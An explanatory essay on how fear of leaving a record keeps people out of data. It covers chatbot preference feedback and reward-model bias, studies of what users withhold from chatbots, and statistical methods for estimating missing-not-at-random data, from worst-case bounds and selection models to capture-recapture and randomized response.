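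*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes what a reward model needs to predict how people would react to answers they haven't seen. It treats the prompt and the two answers as something like a medical treatment, and the person's vote as the outcome. Clinical trials assign treatments at random, but when users write their own prompts, the answers they see depend on their interests. Doctors, for example, ask about obscure conditions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model may then learn that people in general like jargon in medical answers.

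Adjusting for the kind of user can remove this bias if two conditions hold. The first is that, among users of the same kind, no hidden trait influences both which texts people see and how they judge them. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of user has some chance of seeing every kind of text.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study who sees which text, rather than who stays silent, but fear can cause both conditions to fail. Within any group a developer can define, some people are more frightened than others, and this may affect both what they ask and what they like. If women in Texas never ask a chatbot about abortion, the developer has no votes from them on answers about abortion, and reweighting can't make up for votes that don't exist. The reward model will still score those answers, by extrapolating from what Texan women liked on other topics or from what women elsewhere liked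 on this one.

### What people keep from chatbots

Some people avoid asking chatbots about abortion. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. Of the nine who lived in states that ban abortion, six said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it, mainly because of the legal risk, and two had asked or would ask. Of the nine in states where abortion is legal, five had asked or would ask and four would not, though some of those four preferred a more reliable source.

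Fifteen of the 18 people deliberately kept some information from chatbots, such as their names or details of their health. One woman in Tennessee wanted to ask about miscarriage but decided against it. Another, in Texas, kept her questions general and accepted that she would get general answers. A reward model trained on her approval of those answers might wrongly infer that she likes vague advice.

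One participant in Washington State, where abortion is legal, worried that if she asked a chatbot about abortion out of curiosity and later had a miscarriage, someone with access to her history might conclude that she had ended the pregnancy. Her concern is reasonable even if no one has yet misused a chatbot's records this way, because she couldn't take the question back.

Yet most participants were comfortable using chatbots for other questions about reproductive health, and 11 had disclosed personal details. The study recruited only people who already used chatbots for this purpose, which excluded anyone too worried to use one at all. Kaleva and colleagues therefore can't estimate how common avoidance is.

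*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) included people who reject chatbots. Its survey of 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, ran in August and September 2026 and covered 15 situations in which someone might want advice about health or relationships. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The 95% credible interval ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, so the gap is probable but its size is very uncertain, partly because the comparison group had only 13 people.

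Some of this avoidance comes from fear of leaving a record. A transgender man who otherwise felt positive about chatbots wouldn't discuss his gender or sexual orientation with one, in case the government was using it to track transgender people. He wrote, "i try not to leave a record". But many other respondents preferred to talk to friends, doubted that a machine could understand them, or disliked AI altogether, so treating the whole gap as strategic absence would overstate the role of fear.

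#### Saying one thing and typing another

Many people share sensitive information with chatbots even though they worry about it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT. 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

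Each participant also rated 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in who received the conversations, why, and with what safeguards. People found sharing less appropriate if nobody had told them about the data collection, or if the conversations still identified them. These effects were small, at most about four points on a 100-point scale. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a government agency made no detectable difference.

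That last result seems to contradict the idea that people hide because of who might use a record, but it is an average over 300 ChatGPT users, and most ChatGPT users have no particular reason to fear a government agency. We can learn little from it about the few who do, such as a woman in Texas who might worry more about the police reading her questions than about a hospital reading them. The scenarios were also hypothetical and described "a government agency" without saying which one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that users may care about distinctions the scenarios didn't capture.

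People may also share information because they aren't thinking about privacy while they work. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing documents. The materials contained names, addresses and other personal details. In the first session, the students focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. They protected more of the sensitive details in the second session, when a panel highlighted them before each message was sent and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones.

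Every student did the session without the panel first, so practice may account for some of the change. The details also came from a made-up scenario, and the students had nothing to lose by revealing them. Still, the study suggests that a warning can change what people disclose. If so, a developer that adds one will collect different conversations from the same users, and some of the missing details won't look missing because users will have replaced them with fake ones.

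#### Telling a chatbot more than a person

People sometimes tell a chatbot more than they tell other people. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in Britain with conditions such as depression and anxiety who used chatbots for support. One man had held things back from his therapist but felt able to tell ChatGPT, because he didn't expect it to judge him. Another said sexual anxiety was much easier to raise with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Some, including a man whose father had cancer, wanted to avoid burdening friends or family.

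Hobbs and colleagues found the same among people who had not come out as LGBTQ+. Because they were still in the closet, one respondent had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation. Another, a lesbian in a rural, religious area, thought a chatbot would be less biased about gender than the people around her.

The direction of the error depends on whom people are hiding from. Someone who fears her neighbors' judgment may tell a chatbot things she wouldn't tell a survey interviewer, while someone who fears prosecution may confide in her best friend but not in the chatbot. A developer that learned only from chatbot conversations could overestimate how common some secrets are and underestimate others, and a single correction for "sensitive topics" would make one of those errors worse.

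These studies concern what people type, not how they rate answers. The two are connected because a user who never asks a question can't rate the answer. But someone might also ask a risky question and then avoid rating the answer, which none of these studies measured.

### Inferring approval from silence

Developers would like to learn from what users do anyway, such as copying or sharing an answer, because this feedback costs nothing to collect. But most satisfied users do neither. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method meant to identify which silent users were satisfied. It is the most direct attempt among these studies to correct a reward model for missing feedback.

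The method starts from a simple equation:

observed feedback = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 otherwise. Action is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on this answer and 0 otherwise. The developer sees a copied answer only if both are 1, so three of the four possible groups look identical:

| Group | Liked the answer | Disposed to act | What the developer sees |
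|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure is wrong about the "positive and passive" group, who like an answer but don't copy it. It would also learn to score casual conversation too low compared with factual answers, because people often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoyed it.

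ImplicitRM trains two estimators at once. One predicts p, the probability that a user likes a given answer, and the other predicts a, the probability that the user is disposed to act. If a user copied the answer, the method counts it as liked. If not, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the user liked it anyway. Apart from a small constant, this is

w = p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

Suppose the current estimates are that 60% of users like an answer and 50% are disposed to act. A silent user then has a 43% chance of having liked it. The method trains the preference estimator on these probabilities instead of on definite labels, by minimizing the average of

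−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

where w is 1 for every copied answer. A matching formula trains the estimator of action. The method holds the values of w fixed while it adjusts both estimators, then recalculates them and repeats.

#### How well it works

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every answer has a rating. They hid some of the ratings to imitate silent users, trained reward models on the rest, and compared the models' predictions with complete ratings for other answers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method explained.

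| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (silence counts as dislike) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM explained the most variation on all three. It beat the best alternative by much less than it beat no correction, so most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also do. ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than with no correction when only a tenth of the liked answers showed any feedback, and about 0.10 higher when nine tenths did.

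Plain propensity weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of answers that seldom attract feedback, did worse on HelpSteer than no correction by this measure, although its average absolute error was slightly smaller. The researchers attribute this to such methods still counting silence as dislike. Giving a mislabeled answer more weight increases the effect of the wrong label.

Language models trained with the improved reward models also gave safer responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small model trained with ImplicitRM's scores responded safely 93% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained without a correction. Another language model judged which responses were safe.

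#### Why fear is harder

All of these experiments simulated users' silence. A simulated user who liked an answer always acted, and one who disliked it acted half the time. The researchers then hid or restored feedback at random until the desired share of liked answers was marked as copied. As described, this gives every liked answer the same chance of showing feedback, whatever its topic, whereas frightened users would see some answers as much riskier to endorse than others. The UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4, so the preferences ImplicitRM recovered from that dataset weren't human.

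A related weakness is that the method's training objective is proven unbiased only if the estimated probabilities for the four groups are already correct. The feedback shows only how often people copy an answer, which is the share who like it multiplied by the share of those who act. If 30% of users copy an answer, 60% may like it and half of those act, or 30% may like it and all of them act. To choose between such explanations, the method relies on patterns across texts and whatever the underlying language model has already learned. In the main experiments, that model was an existing reward model, already trained to predict what people like, though ImplicitRM also improved results with general language models.

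The derivation also assumes that, for a given answer, whether users act on it is independent of whether they like it. Fear violates this assumption, because the people who find an answer about evading deportation useful are the ones with a reason not to be seen copying it. In principle, the method could still work if it learned how often the people who like each answer act on it, since only they copy it. But it would have to learn separate rates for answers that look very similar.

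Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about abortion with a list of clinics in other states or a suggestion to see a doctor. The list would please 60% of users and the suggestion would please 40%. People who like the suggestion copy it half the time, but people who like the list are nervous and copy it only a tenth of the time. The developer therefore sees copying rates of 20% for the suggestion and 6% for the list. A method for correcting missing feedback might assume that users are equally likely to copy either answer if they like it, because both answer the same question. It would then estimate that 40% like the suggestion and only 12% like the list. The reward model would learn to prefer the less popular answer, as it would have without the correction.

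#### What nobody seems to have measured

A limited search found no study that measures the extent to which fear keeps people out of real preference data. The closest is *WildFeedback*, which found that dissatisfied users give more feedback, but dissatisfaction with an answer has little to do with fear of leaving a record. The interviews show that some people withhold questions from chatbots, but not how many votes are missing or how those votes would have gone.

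A developer could find out more with an experiment like the 2019 Census Test. The developer would tell a random half of its users that it stores their feedback separately from their accounts (and do so), tell the other half nothing, and compare how often each half votes and what they prefer. If the promise raised votes on answers about abortion or immigration much more than votes on answers about cooking, fear would be the likely reason. The difference between the halves would still be a lower bound on the missing votes, because users who don't believe the promise would stay silent in both.

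## Estimating what the missing records would have said

Most analysts can't run an experiment like that. Their records already have gaps, and they have to estimate what the missing people would have added.

Suppose a clinic serves 1,000 people and has records for 700 of them, 70 of whom (10%) have diabetes. The other 300 have stayed away, and the clinic knows only that they exist.

Say a clinic has records for 700 of 1,000 people, and 10% of those 700 are ill. If the other 300 records are missing at random (MAR), the absent are as likely to be ill as the people on record, because the clinic has no other facts to tell them apart, so the illness rate for all 1,000 is also 10%. Without that assumption, the 300 could all be healthy, which makes 70 people ill (7%), or all be ill, which makes 370 (37%). If f is the share of people on record and p is the illness rate among them, these worst-case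 bounds run from f × p to f × p + (1 − f). Their width always equals the missing share, here 30 percentage points.

The statistician William Cochran invented such worst-case bounds for surveys but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski revived and developed the idea from 1989 on. Narrowing the range requires more assumptions or information. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski describes the drawback of adding assumptions as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Stronger assumptions make the conclusions more useful but less credible.

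### Reweighting the people on record

Suppose the clinic also knows which of two districts each of the 1,000 people lives in.

| District | People | On record | Ill people on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 400 (80%) | 16 |
| South | 500 | 300 (60%) | 54 |

Inverse propensity weighting counts each person on record as 1 divided by their response propensity. A northerner counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and a southerner as 1/0.6 = 1.67. The 16 ill northerners then stand for 20 people and the 54 ill southerners for 90, so the estimate is 110 ill people in 1,000, or 11%.

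Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, m(X), which predicts illness from the facts X that the clinic has for everyone. With π(X) for the propensity, Y for illness, and R equal to 1 for people on record and 0 for the rest, the estimate is the average over all 1,000 people of

m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / π(X)

Suppose the illness model is poor and predicts 10% in both districts, or 100 ill people in total. The North's records should then include 40 ill people but include only 16, so the correction is −24/0.8 = −30. The South's should include 30 but include 54, so the correction is 24/0.6 = +40. The corrected total is 100 − 30 + 40 = 110, as before. If the illness model were right and the propensities wrong, the corrections would add up to zero and the total would still be 110, so only one of the two models has to be right.

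Neither method helps if illness affects absence within a district. Suppose fear keeps away sick southerners in particular, so that 80 of the 200 absent southerners are ill, rather than the 36 that the weights imply. The true rate is then 15.4%, but both methods still return 11%. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) acknowledges that the observed data alone generally provide no strongly robust estimate of the mean for people who didn't respond.

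Weighting also fails when some people have no chance of being on record, since their weight would be 1 divided by zero. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, a paper on clinical trials, explains that a larger sample can't solve this because there are no similar people left to reweight. Very small chances also cause problems. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of hospital tests, the estimated chance of measuring a heart marker called BNP was below 1% in 626 episodes, and doctors had measured it in three of them. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 9.3% to 10.9%, but capping the most extreme weights lowered it to 8.5%, so the direction of the correction depended on the cap.

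### Learning from people who were hard to persuade

Selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, allow absence to depend on the outcome itself. However, they require a variable that affects whether people respond but is unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose the clinic built its records through two outreach workers and randomly assigned 500 people to each. Worker A signed up 400 people, 43 of them ill. Worker B was less persuasive and signed up 300, 27 of them ill. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about 300 of A's recruits would have signed up with either worker, and about 27 of those (9%) are ill. The other 100 signed up only because A was more persuasive, and 16 of them (16%) are ill, so illness rises with reluctance to sign up.

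A fifth of the population would refuse even worker A, so the model has to extrapolate their illness rate. If illness rises with reluctance in a straight line, 19.5% of them are ill, and the overall rate is 12.5%. Heckman's original version assumes a normal distribution instead of a straight line.

*Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* sets out the model for surveys that offer HIV tests. In simplified notation, a person agrees to the test if

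xβ + zγ + u > 0

and has HIV if

xδ + ε > 0

Here x stands for known facts such as age, z for the interviewer, and u and ε for everything unobserved. If u and ε are correlated, the unobserved reasons for refusing are related to infection. The interviewer appears only in the first equation, which helps the analyst estimate that correlation.

*Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* (McGovern, Marra and colleagues, 2015) applies such a model in rural South Africa, where people who suspect they have HIV may refuse a test because they fear disclosure. When interviewers asked people to take a test, only 35% of the women and 27% of the men agreed.

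| Estimated HIV prevalence | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who took the test | 24% | 16% |
| Filling in the rest under MAR | 27% | 18% |
| Selection model (95% confidence interval) | 33% (27–40%) | 25% (15–35%) |

McGovern and colleagues also tried other distributions for u and ε, so the results don't depend on the normal curve. They still assume that which interviewer a respondent gets is unrelated to the respondent's HIV status. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, which covers surveys in seven African countries, calls that assumption "conceptually untestable". It could be false if, for instance, supervisors send their best interviewers to the hardest areas. Assigning interviewers at random within each area would make it much safer.

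### A test against Norwegian registers

Nobody knows the true HIV rate in those surveys, so they can't show whether the correction worked. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey for which the true answers were available. In spring 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and it linked everyone it invited, including those who didn't respond, to employers' reports. Of those invited online, 47% took part. Each invitation offered a randomly chosen chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a card worth about $110. This gave the selection models what they need, a factor that affects whether people respond but not what their true answers are.

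| Method | Estimated employment before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Employers' reports (the truth) | 57% |
| Participants, uncorrected | 65% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30–83% |
| Bounds that also use the random incentives | 34–83% |
| Selection model with a straight line | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

The worst-case bounds were correct but too wide to be very useful, and the selection models produced larger errors than making no correction. Reweighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial errors. For job losses in the group with the best odds of winning a prize, reweighting increased the error from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

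Dutz and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of nonparticipant. Nearly all the people brought in by the incentive had jobs, so the models assumed that those still missing were at least as likely to work. But only 55% of the people brought in by reminder emails were employed, compared with 65% of those who answered early without an incentive. Apparently some people were too busy to take part, while others had never seen the invitation and were less likely to have a job.

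A new model that allowed for both kinds gave bounds that contained the true value for five of the six outcomes. It needed the extra assumption that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure that came from the experience of Statistics Norway's survey staff. A version with narrower bounds still put average earnings before the lockdown at $4,171 to $4,376 a month, while the true average was $3,096.

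This was a fairly easy test, because few Norwegians had reason to fear a survey about work. The people missing from a clinic's records may include frightened people, busy people and people who have never heard of the clinic. By offering a small prize, researchers would learn mostly about the busy people.

### Assuming a difference and varying it

An analyst who doesn't trust any estimate of the selection can state a range of assumptions and report what each implies. A pattern-mixture model does this by giving the people on record and the absent separate illness rates. For the clinic,

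overall rate = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × rate among the absent

| Odds of illness among the absent, relative to people on record | Ill among the absent | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 8.6% |
| Equal (MAR) | 10% | 10.0% |
| Twice | 18% | 12.5% |
| Three times | 25% | 14.5% |
| Ten times | 53% | 22.8% |

The odds of illness among people on record are 1 to 9. Tripling them for the 300 absent people gives 3 to 9, so 75 of those people are ill and the total number of ill people is 145. The same assumption implies that 48% of ill people are on record, compared with 74% of healthy people. These percentages may be easier to compare with outside evidence about who stays away.

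Sensitivity analysis is most useful when there is a decision to make. Suppose the clinic would hire a second nurse if more than 15% of the population were ill. Hiring would be justified only if the odds of illness among absent people were more than about 3.3 times the odds among people in the data. The staff can then debate whether 3.3 is plausible, which is a better question than whether the data are missing at random.

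One such analysis has passed a test against known vaccination rates. In May 2021 the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey overstated the share of American adults with a COVID-19 vaccination by 14 percentage points, and a survey of Facebook users overstated it by 17. Both surveys had at least tens of thousands of respondents, but their response rates were very low, and people who opposed vaccines may have been less willing to answer. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, predicted vaccination from respondents' age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, then compared the average prediction for respondents with that for the whole population.

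The difference between those averages is the visible part of the bias. To allow for the hidden part, the model multiplies the difference, measured in standard deviations, by

(φ + (1 − φ)ρ) / (φρ + (1 − φ))

ρ is the correlation between the predictions and an underlying inclination to be vaccinated. φ is the assumption to vary, from 0 (MAR) to 1, where response depends on that inclination rather than on the predictions. When ρ is 0.5, the multiplier runs from 0.5 to 2. When ρ is 0.25, it runs from 0.25 to 4, so weak predictions produce wide intervals.

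Averaged over all values of φ, the model's intervals contained the official vaccination figure in every wave of both surveys. The surveys' own intervals contained it only twice. With φ set to its middle value, 0.5, the model's estimates were close to the official figure in every wave of the Facebook survey but overcorrected the early waves of the other survey.

The method depends on the hidden bias running in the same direction as the visible one. If respondents had matched the population on all five characteristics, the model would have estimated no bias at any φ, even if a hidden bias existed. Fear of deportation could produce such a hidden bias, because two people of the same age, sex, education, race and ethnicity may not share it.

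Allowing for even modest hidden differences can leave most conclusions uncertain. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, studied a lender that sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. The analysis allowed good risks to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same recorded characteristics. Of the nine characteristics that had looked statistically significant among accepted customers, only one, the lowest credit rating class, still had a clear direction of effect.

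### When the missing values are recoverable

Some quantities can be recovered even when data are missing not at random (MNAR). In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl use diagrams called missingness graphs to find out which ones. Arrows in the graph run from causes to their effects, and each variable that may have missing values gets an extra point representing whatever hides or reveals them. A quantity is recoverable if, assuming the diagram is right, some procedure would give estimates that approach the true value as the data grow.

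When a value affects whether it is recorded, analysts generally cannot recover its distribution. For example, if people hide their income because it is very high or very low, no algorithm can reconstruct the distribution of incomes from those answers alone, however many people respond.

Other MNAR patterns are less damaging. Suppose ill patients tend to skip the question about income, and poor patients tend to skip the question about illness. Each gap then depends on a value that may itself be missing. But the patients who answered about illness show how illness affects whether people report their income, and those who gave their income show how income affects whether people report illness. If skipping one question doesn't otherwise influence skipping the other, combining the two patterns gives correct weights for the complete records.

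*Full Law Identification In Graphical Models Of Missing Data* (2020) proves that, in diagrams without hidden common causes, only two structures make it impossible to recover both the values and the process that hides them. In one, a value causes its own absence. In the other, called a "colluder", a value and its absence both affect whether a second value is missing. Fear can easily create both structures. A woman without legal status may skip the question about status because of what her answer would be, and having skipped it, she may be more careful about giving her address.

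If absence depends on immigration status but not on illness among people of the same status, the complete records still give the correct illness rate for each status. The overall rate remains unknown because those records don't show how many people have each status.

#### Using a shadow variable

Even when a value causes its own absence, a shadow variable can make it recoverable. *Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"* (2025) defines a shadow variable as a fully measured predictor of the outcome that is unrelated to missingness once the analyst accounts for the outcome and other measured facts. Heckman's model requires roughly the reverse, a variable that affects response but not the outcome.

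Suppose the clinic has an old blood test for all 1,000 people, taken before anyone was afraid to come. Of the people on record, 80% of the ill had a high result then, compared with 20% of the healthy. In the whole population, 287 people (28.7%) had one. If p is the true illness rate,

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.287

so p = 0.145, or 14.5%. The clinic doesn't need to know why people stayed away. It only has to assume that, among equally ill people, the old result didn't affect who came.

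The clinic can't tell from the calculation whether that assumption is false. The true rate could be 10%, with people who had high results staying away for some other reason, and the clinic would still calculate 14.5% from the same figures.

The shadow variable also has to predict the outcome well. The calculation divides by the difference between 80% and 20%, so an error of one point in the 28.7% becomes an error of 1.7 points in the answer. If the rates of high results were 25% among ill people and 20% among healthy people, the same error would become 20 points. For outcomes with more than two values, the shadow variable needs enough variation to distinguish all of them, a condition called completeness. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) drops that condition and gives a range instead of a single answer. The range narrows as the AI-generated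 measurements become better predictors of the outcome.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) acknowledges that good shadow variables are hard to find. It gives the example of a parent's report on a child standing in for a teacher's missing assessment. In the lender's data, Bücker found no usable shadow variable among 13 characteristics. The four that might have been unrelated to acceptance hardly predicted repayment. With a weak shadow variable, the data were consistent with good risks having odds of acceptance anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of bad risks.

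Bücker also proves that this was to be expected if a lender accepts people according to the best available score for predicting repayment, because any characteristic that improves the score also affects who is accepted. The exception is a characteristic whose effect on repayment the score can't represent, such as a curved relationship when the score allows only straight lines.

A shadow variable must predict what a person is hiding but play no part in her decision to hide. If a woman considers which facts would make a record dangerous, those facts affect her absence, so the analyst can't use them as shadow variables.

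### Neural networks for MNAR data

Recent machine-learning methods fill gaps with neural networks that can capture much more complicated patterns than a table of districts, but they still need an assumption about why values are missing.

A model called not-MIWAE jointly learns the data and the process that hides them. *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a common setting in which each value's chance of being present depends only on the value itself. Mohan and Pearl's diagrams identify this case as unrecoverable without further information, which the modeler has to supply by assuming a shape for the dependence. The review also warns that an overly flexible model of the hiding process can unbalance the training. ImplicitRM, which infers silent users' approval, also relies on assumptions that its data can't confirm.

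*Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) proposes a model and gives conditions under which only one explanation fits the data. In simulations, deep models built for data missing not at random (MNAR) generally filled gaps more accurately than MICE and MissForest, two standard methods that assume data are missing at random. GINA, an older deep model, lost that advantage in one setting, possibly because several explanations fitted the data equally well.

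*Emputation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the user to state an assumption about how values go missing. That assumption determines which known values the program masks during training and which records it learns from. The paper proves that, for a broad class of assumptions including several MNAR ones, the best possible model under this training recovers the right distribution if the stated assumption is true.

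Tests of these methods tend to leave out people who never appear in the data. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Missing Covariates* (2026), a comparison from November with applications to Alzheimer's disease, simulated MNAR gaps in a spinal fluid measurement. About 58% of the values were missing, but the researchers kept every person's chance of a missing value between 5% and 95% so that all methods could learn from extreme cases. A method that does well in this test may fail for a patient who would never give the clinic a sample.

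### Finding out about the absent

The most direct way to replace some of these assumptions with new information is to follow up a random sample of the missing people. If the clinic traces 60 of its 300 absentees and 15 are ill, it can estimate 25% for the absent and 14.5% overall, with a margin of error from roughly 11% to 18%. It doesn't need a theory about why they stayed away. But if it can trace only 40 of the 60, and 10 of those are ill, the problem returns for the other 20, who may be the most frightened because they have avoided the clinic twice. They could all be healthy or all be ill, so the overall estimate becomes 12% to 22%, even before allowing for chance.

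With record linkage, researchers look for the missing people in another file, as they did for the 2019 Census Test, or for those people's combined effect, as in the payroll check on the Current Population Survey. If a pharmacy's records cover 200 of the 300 absentees and show that 50 of them are ill, the worst-case bounds for the whole population shrink from 7–37% to 12–22%. The remaining ten points of uncertainty come from the 100 people in neither file.

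Linkage depends on the second file being accurate and the matches being correct. People who are afraid can undermine both, for example by using a relative's name at the pharmacy. Linking files may also worsen the problem it is meant to solve, since many people hide because one office might see another's records.

### Counting people who are on no list

The clinic in the example knows it serves 1,000 people, but often nobody knows how many people are missing. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate that number from the overlap between lists.

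Suppose the clinic has 700 names, a food bank has 400, and 280 people are on both lists. The clinic therefore reaches 70% of the food bank's clients. If it reaches the same share of everyone, the population is 700/0.7 = 1,000. In general,

population = first list × second list / overlap

*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives the conditions for using two lists to estimate how many people are missing from both. Nobody enters or leaves the population between the lists, records are matched perfectly, neither list includes people outside the population, and being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other.

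Fear violates the last condition. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people avoid every list. The clinic's 700 names and the food bank's 400 then all come from the other 800 people. If the two lists are independent among those 800, the overlap is 350, and the formula gives 700 × 400 / 350 = 800, which misses all 200 people who avoid lists. The undercount also makes worst-case bounds too narrow. Assuming a population of 800, the clinic would put the illness rate between about 9% and 21%, instead of 7% and 37%.

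The formula can also overestimate the population. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example with two regions. People in one have a 90% chance of being on the first list and a 10% chance of being on the second, and people in the other have the reverse. With 500 people in each region, both lists have 500 names but only 90 overlap, so the formula gives almost 2,800 people instead of 1,000. Doing the calculation separately for each region corrects the error, and the same approach would work for fear if the lists recorded who was afraid.

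An analyst can at least vary the assumption. Let θ be how many times higher the odds of being on one list are for people on the other. The number on neither list is then

θ × (clinic only × food bank only) / both

With 350 people on the clinic's list only, 50 on the food bank's only and 350 on both, the number of people on neither list is 50θ. If the lists are independent (θ = 1), that gives 50 unseen people, while the true figure of 250 requires θ = 5. The two lists alone can't show which value of θ is right. Adding lists helps only if the hidden people appear on some of them, and *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) warns that even models for many lists rest on assumptions nobody can verify.

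#### Reaching hidden people through their contacts

Respondent-driven sampling finds members of a hidden group through each other. *Evaluation of the role of location and distance in recruitment* describes how researchers choose a few initial participants, called seeds, and usually give each three coupons for recruiting others they know. The recruits get coupons in turn, and everyone receives a reward for taking part and for recruiting. Analysts then give less weight to people with many contacts in the group, because those people had more chances to receive a coupon.

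An invitation from a friend may reassure someone who would never answer an official letter, but the recruit still has to turn up, and news of arrests can stop the chain of referrals. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* reports that recruitment for a survey there fell after police arrested three activists in June 2008. It recovered in August, fell again after arrests of alleged homosexuals in September, and stayed low until the survey ended. Participants redeemed only 455 of 1,706 coupons. Some loss is normal, so the number of unredeemed coupons doesn't measure fear, but the timing of the two drops suggests that the arrests contributed. The men who kept coming were probably less frightened than those who stopped.

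Network scale-up estimates the size of a hidden group without contacting its members. Interviewers ask ordinary residents how many people they know, and how many of those belong to the group. If respondents in a city of 100,000 know 200 people on average, including two in the group, the estimate is 1% of the city, or 1,000 people. Respondents have little to fear from the question, but they can count only the members they know about. If half of the group's members hide their membership from acquaintances, the estimate falls to 500. Even a correct estimate of the group's size doesn't show how many members are ill.

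### Methods, assumptions and failures

| Method | What it must assume | How it fails under fear |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | The number of missing people is known | Often too wide to guide a decision |
| Propensity weighting, doubly robust estimation | MAR, and some chance of response for everyone | Similar people on record can't stand in for those who hide |
| Heckman's selection model | Something shifts response but not the outcome, and the pattern extends to people nobody reached | The most frightened differ from those whom persuasion brings in |
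| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the hidden difference | The range is too narrow or in the wrong direction |
| Shadow variable | It predicts the outcome but doesn't otherwise affect response | People decide whether to hide using the same fact |
| Neural imputation for MNAR data | A stated or built-in reason for the gaps | The reason is wrong, or some people never appear |
| Follow-up sample | The researchers can reach the people they select | The same people refuse again |
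| Record linkage | Accurate files and correct matches | People avoid both files or use other names |
| Capture-recapture | Independent lists | The same people avoid every list, so the count is too low |
| Respondent-driven sampling | Contacts connect the group, and recruits come forward | Arrests or rumors stop recruitment |
| Network scale-up | Acquaintances know who belongs to the group | Members hide it from them too |

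## Collecting data so that people have less reason to hide

Statistical correction requires guessing the answers that people never gave. An organization that is still collecting data can instead try to give people less to fear from answering.

### Randomized response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way to survey people without learning any individual's answer. In a version for a clinic, each patient gets a spinner. With probability p it points to the statement "I am at risk of deportation", and otherwise to "I am not at risk of deportation". The patient spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement is true. If π is the share of patients at risk, then

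P(yes) = π × p + (1 − π) × (1 − p)

and the clinic can solve for π:

π = (share who say yes − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

At the clinic with 1,000 patients, the estimate from an ordinary question about immigration status was that 10% were at risk, when the true share was 20%. With p = 0.75, and if everyone follows the rules, about 150 of the 200 at-risk patients say yes, and so do about 200 of the other 800. The share of yes answers is 35%, and (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 gives the correct 20%.

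The spinner adds noise. If the 1,000 patients are a random sample of a larger population, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for honest answers to a direct question. Warner calculated that for a trait shared by half the population, a survey with this spinner needs about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. The spinner is still worth using if a direct question would give an estimate that is off by ten points.

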